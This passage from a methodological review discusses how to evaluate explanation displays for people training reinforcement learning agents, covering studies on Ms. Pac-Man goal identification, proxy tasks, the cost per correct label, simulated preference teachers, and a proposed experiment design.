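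They also recommend a comparison group that sees no explanation. Suppose Pac-Man goes straight on in 70% of the test states. Someone who always answers "straight on" will score 70%, so a score of 72% with a new display would be very weak evidence that the display helps, even though random guessing among four moves would score 25%.

### Two surveys on what the agent will do later

A doctoral thesis by Towers (2025), *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, shows how much the choice of question matters. It includes two surveys on explanations of an agent's future behaviour, and only one had questions with a right answer.

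The simplest of these explanations is a video of what the agent did in a similar situation. The program stores 60,000 moments of play and converts each one, $o_i$, into a list of numbers, $E(o_i)$. To explain a new moment $\hat o$, it finds the closest stored one:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert E(o_i) - E(\hat o) \rVert$$

It then plays the next 50 frames, which last five seconds. In two other versions, the video shows one "skill", a stretch of behaviour with a single purpose, and one of those versions adds a written description.

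In the earlier survey, 26 university students rated the three kinds of video and two kinds of saliency map on three Atari games. The videos averaged between 3.3 and 4.0 out of 5, and both maps averaged 2.5. In direct comparisons, students chose a video over a map 83.3% of the time on average. They also rated how well they could predict the agent's next action, but they made no actual predictions. Towers acknowledges that the survey shows what people preferred, but not whether the explanations worked.

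Each comparison may also have involved only six of the 26 people. The percentages for individual pairs are all multiples of one sixth, such as 17%, 33% and 67%. With all 26 people, 17% would be impossible, because four people would be 15% and five would be 19%. Students also liked the skill videos even though a separate analysis in the thesis found that the program's skills were less coherent than skills a person had labelled by hand.

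For the later survey, Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a game much like Pac-Man. Each agent had a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. The survey asked 100 people recruited online to pick an agent's goal from these four. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Random guessing would get about 25% of the answers right.

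The last three columns combine the published counts for "confident" and "very confident" answers.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Rated understanding, out of 5 | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53% | 3.56 | 68% | 57% | 46% |
| Summary of the next 40 expected rewards | 35% | 3.01 | 45% | 37% | 34% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 29% | 3.50 | 55% | 28% | 30% |
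| SARFA saliency map | 23% | 3.23 | 47% | 24% | 22% |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal. The reward summary worked well mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. Only that agent had negative expected rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

SARFA had helped chess players by highlighting the pieces behind a winning move, but in Ms. Pac-Man, people using it scored slightly below chance. A highlighted ghost could mean that the agent is hunting it or fleeing from it.

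The survey had no group without an explanation, but the sentence naming the next action is close to giving no explanation, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a sentence as a baseline. The video raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points over that baseline. The video is a clip of the agent playing, so this result favours showing people relevant behaviour over giving them reasons for it.

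### Sure but wrong

A designer who relied on people's ratings would have misjudged the displays. People said they understood the agent's goal almost as well from the next-action sentence as from the video, but they were much less accurate with the sentence. They gave the reward summary the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, yet it came second in accuracy.

Confidence was not a much better guide to accuracy. With the next-action sentence, people were confident in more than half of their answers but no more accurate when confident than when unsure. The HIGHLIGHTS experiments had a similar problem. Confidence was a good indication of accuracy only with the video.

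The word "confident" doesn't correspond to a particular success rate, so researchers can't calculate how well calibrated these people were. They could instead ask viewers for a percentage and check it the same way as an agent's displayed confidence. If a teacher is consistently right in only 64% of the comparisons they call 80% certain, researchers can treat that "80%" as 64% when training the reward model. If the teacher is just as accurate when they report 60% certainty as when they report 90%, their reported confidence is useless for weighting answers.

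People who spent longer on the survey did somewhat better (correlation 0.325). With 100 participants, a correlation of this size has a p-value of about 0.001, although Towers and colleagues call the correlation weak and write that slower people were not significantly more accurate. It may mean that careful thought helped, or just that some people rushed. The researchers checked at the start whether people understood the instructions, but not whether they kept paying attention.

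### When people can ignore the explanation

A teacher who only has to choose between two clips could ignore an explanation that anyone trying to identify the agent's goal has to study. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether this difference matters, using a simulated AI rather than a reinforcement learning agent. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food.

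In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the task people will really do. In the other, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Half of the explanations showed four similar plates, and half listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

People's preference depended on the task. Among those predicting the AI, 62% preferred the similar plates, while 63% of those judging food with explanations preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, the people judging food were right 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists. A designer who followed their preference would have chosen the display with which they missed more errors. The proxy task of predicting the AI would not have revealed this difference, because people did equally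 well at it with both displays. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suspect that people found the ingredient lists hard work and simply trusted the AI. People judged the food correctly 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's recommendation and 74% with an explanation as well. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates, as in the proxy task, people who followed it blindly would have been right 75% of the time. The explanations helped, but people who had them apparently did no better than the AI alone.

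In a third study, 11 people judged the food while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the proxy task had. Buçinca and colleagues think talking made the participants examine the explanations more carefully. With so few participants, mostly graduate students, the difference might have come from who they were. Still, the result suggests a drawback to asking the Tetris trainers to explain their button presses, because trainers who had to explain each press might have pressed more carefully.

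For a teacher whose job is to correct an agent, predicting the agent's next action is also a proxy task. A display that helps people predict actions may go unread when they are busy giving feedback.

### Minutes per correct label

To compare the costs of two displays, researchers can divide all the time a person spends by the number of correct labels:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{T_{\text{learning}} + T_{\text{viewing}} + T_{\text{answering}}}{\text{number of correct labels}}$$

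In the expert study by Kompatscher and colleagues, participants gave 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise tool than with the pairwise tool in the same 21 minutes, with an error rate of 10.8% instead of 12.8%. At those rates, someone who gave 100 labels with the pairwise tool would get about 87 right, compared with about 167 of 187 with the groupwise tool. That is 1.9 times as many correct labels, and the time per correct label falls from 14.4 to 7.6 seconds.

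This leaves out the time needed to learn the tools. Participants practised with both for half an hour in total. If the groupwise tool takes 19 minutes longer to learn, its advantage disappears over a single 21-minute session, because someone using the other tool could work for 40 minutes instead of 21 and produce 1.9 times as many correct labels. Those 19 minutes would matter much less over four hours of feedback.

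The calculation also treats every label as separate information. Survey statisticians use a simple correction for related answers, which can serve as a rough guide here:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $m$ is the number from each judgement and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels from the same judgement. With four labels per judgement and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1.9, which cancels the whole gain. Kompatscher and colleagues did not report this correlation.

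The measure also rewards guessing. Someone who clicks at random once a second produces a correct label every two seconds, which beats both tools. Subtracting the wrong labels from the correct ones fixes this, because random clicking then scores zero on average.

Whether a display saves time can depend on how wrong labels are counted. DxHF, which splits chatbot answers into claims, raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% but added 18 seconds per comparison. It therefore reduces the time per correct label only if a comparison without it takes more than about four minutes. If each wrong label is subtracted from the number of correct ones, the threshold falls to about 44 seconds. Wrong labels harm training, so the second measure is the better one to report.

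### Teachers that never look at the screen

Human participants are expensive, particularly when researchers have to repeat an experiment for every change of setting. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, add that reusing the same people introduces bias because they learn how the agent behaves. A simulated teacher avoids both problems. The main simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues required 90 training runs, which would have taken people more than 31 hours at 21 minutes of feedback per run.

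The simplest simulated teacher always picks the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers behind *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, consider this unrealistic. Their simulated teachers choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with a rationality coefficient, so they sometimes pick the worse clip. The formula can also use a weighted total of each clip's rewards:

$$V_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^A$$

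$H$ is the length of the clip and $r_t^A$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip A. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip. Suppose clip A earns 10, 0 and 0 points, and clip B earns 0, 0 and 8. With $\gamma$ at 0.8, A counts as 6.4 and B as 8, so the teacher will tend to choose B although A earned more.

*RIME* (2024) lists other habits of simulated teachers from the same benchmark. A teacher may skip a question if both clips have low rewards, call a tie if the rewards are close, or flip its answer with a fixed probability. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses these models, adapting them to approval or disapproval of single clips.

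With a fixed flip rate, mistakes are as likely on an obvious fall as on a subtle stumble, and as likely in the first minute as in the third hour. Real feedback is inconsistent over time, and the method in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) is designed to reduce this inconsistency. Attention can also depend on the display, as it may have when the Tetris trainers saw the uncertainty chart.

The biggest limitation of using simulated teachers to test displays is that they get their rewards directly from the simulator, without using the display. A simulation can show how a set of labels affects training, but not whether a display would lead people to give those labels.

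Agents can score lower when trained on answers from people instead of simulated teachers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for seven sets of recorded robot behaviour, with agents trained once on simulated answers and once on human ones. The average score was 78.6 with simulated teachers and 75.5 with people. The score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking task and from 66.3 to 59.4 on another, while the other five tasks together showed no loss. (The table gives identical simulated results for two of those five, which may be a copying error.) Simulated answers were therefore a good substitute on most of these tasks, but the average doesn't show the large drop on the first walking task.

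Some human tests are only slightly more realistic. In *LEMUR* (2026), both human teachers were authors of the paper. Each compared 200 pairs of clips in under 30 minutes, following a written instruction to prefer either fast running or calm movement. The paper presents this as evidence that the method can work with human feedback, not as a measure of how non-experts behave.

A better check would give people and the program the same pairs. Researchers could fit the program's error settings to half of the human answers and see whether it predicts the other half. They would need to check early and late answers separately. They would also need to repeat the test for each display, because a program fitted to people who watched plain clips might not predict the answers of people who used a map.

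### A study of time, accuracy and the final agent

To measure everything together, researchers would need a task with a score that only they can see. Participants would receive a short written goal, and the researchers would use the hidden score to mark their answers. Suppose the display being tested adds reward bars to clips that an algorithm has selected. The study could work as follows:

1. Randomly assign each person to randomly chosen clips, selected clips, or selected clips with reward bars. Comparing the groups with and without bars separates the effect of the bars from the effect of better clips.
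2. Give everyone the same total time, for example 90 minutes, including the time to learn the tool. Record how long they spend learning, viewing and answering.
3. Mix the same 40 test pairs into everyone's session, show ten of them twice, and don't use any of them for training. Otherwise, each teacher judges different clips, and someone whose agent improves quickly may face harder choices. The error rates in the groupwise study have this problem, because participants partly chose their own comparisons.
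4. Ask for a percentage confidence on the test pairs only, since asking after every answer might make people more careful than usual.
5. Train five agents in parallel on each person's answers, draw the clips from all five, and measure the agents' average hidden score at the end.

Training several agents on each person's answers reduces the number of people needed, because agents trained on the same answers can turn out differently by chance. Suppose final scores have a standard deviation of 300 points between teachers and another 300 between agents with the same teacher. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 200-point difference between two groups, a study would need about 71 people per group with one agent each, or about 43 with five agents each. The groupwise study had ten people in total, although each used both tools.

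The researchers could then retrain the agents on altered sets of labels to find out why one group did better. If the group's lead disappears when every group has the same number of labels, it came from having more labels. If the lead disappears when the researchers use the hidden score to correct everyone's mistakes, it came from having more accurate labels. If the lead remains after both changes, the display probably led people to more informative comparisons. The results would be approximate, because a retrained agent may behave in ways that nobody rated.

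The same design works for a task without a score, such as a double backflip, if separate judges compare the final agents without knowing which display each teacher used. The judges should watch long, unselected recordings, because a highlight reel could leave out the failures that the teachers missed.
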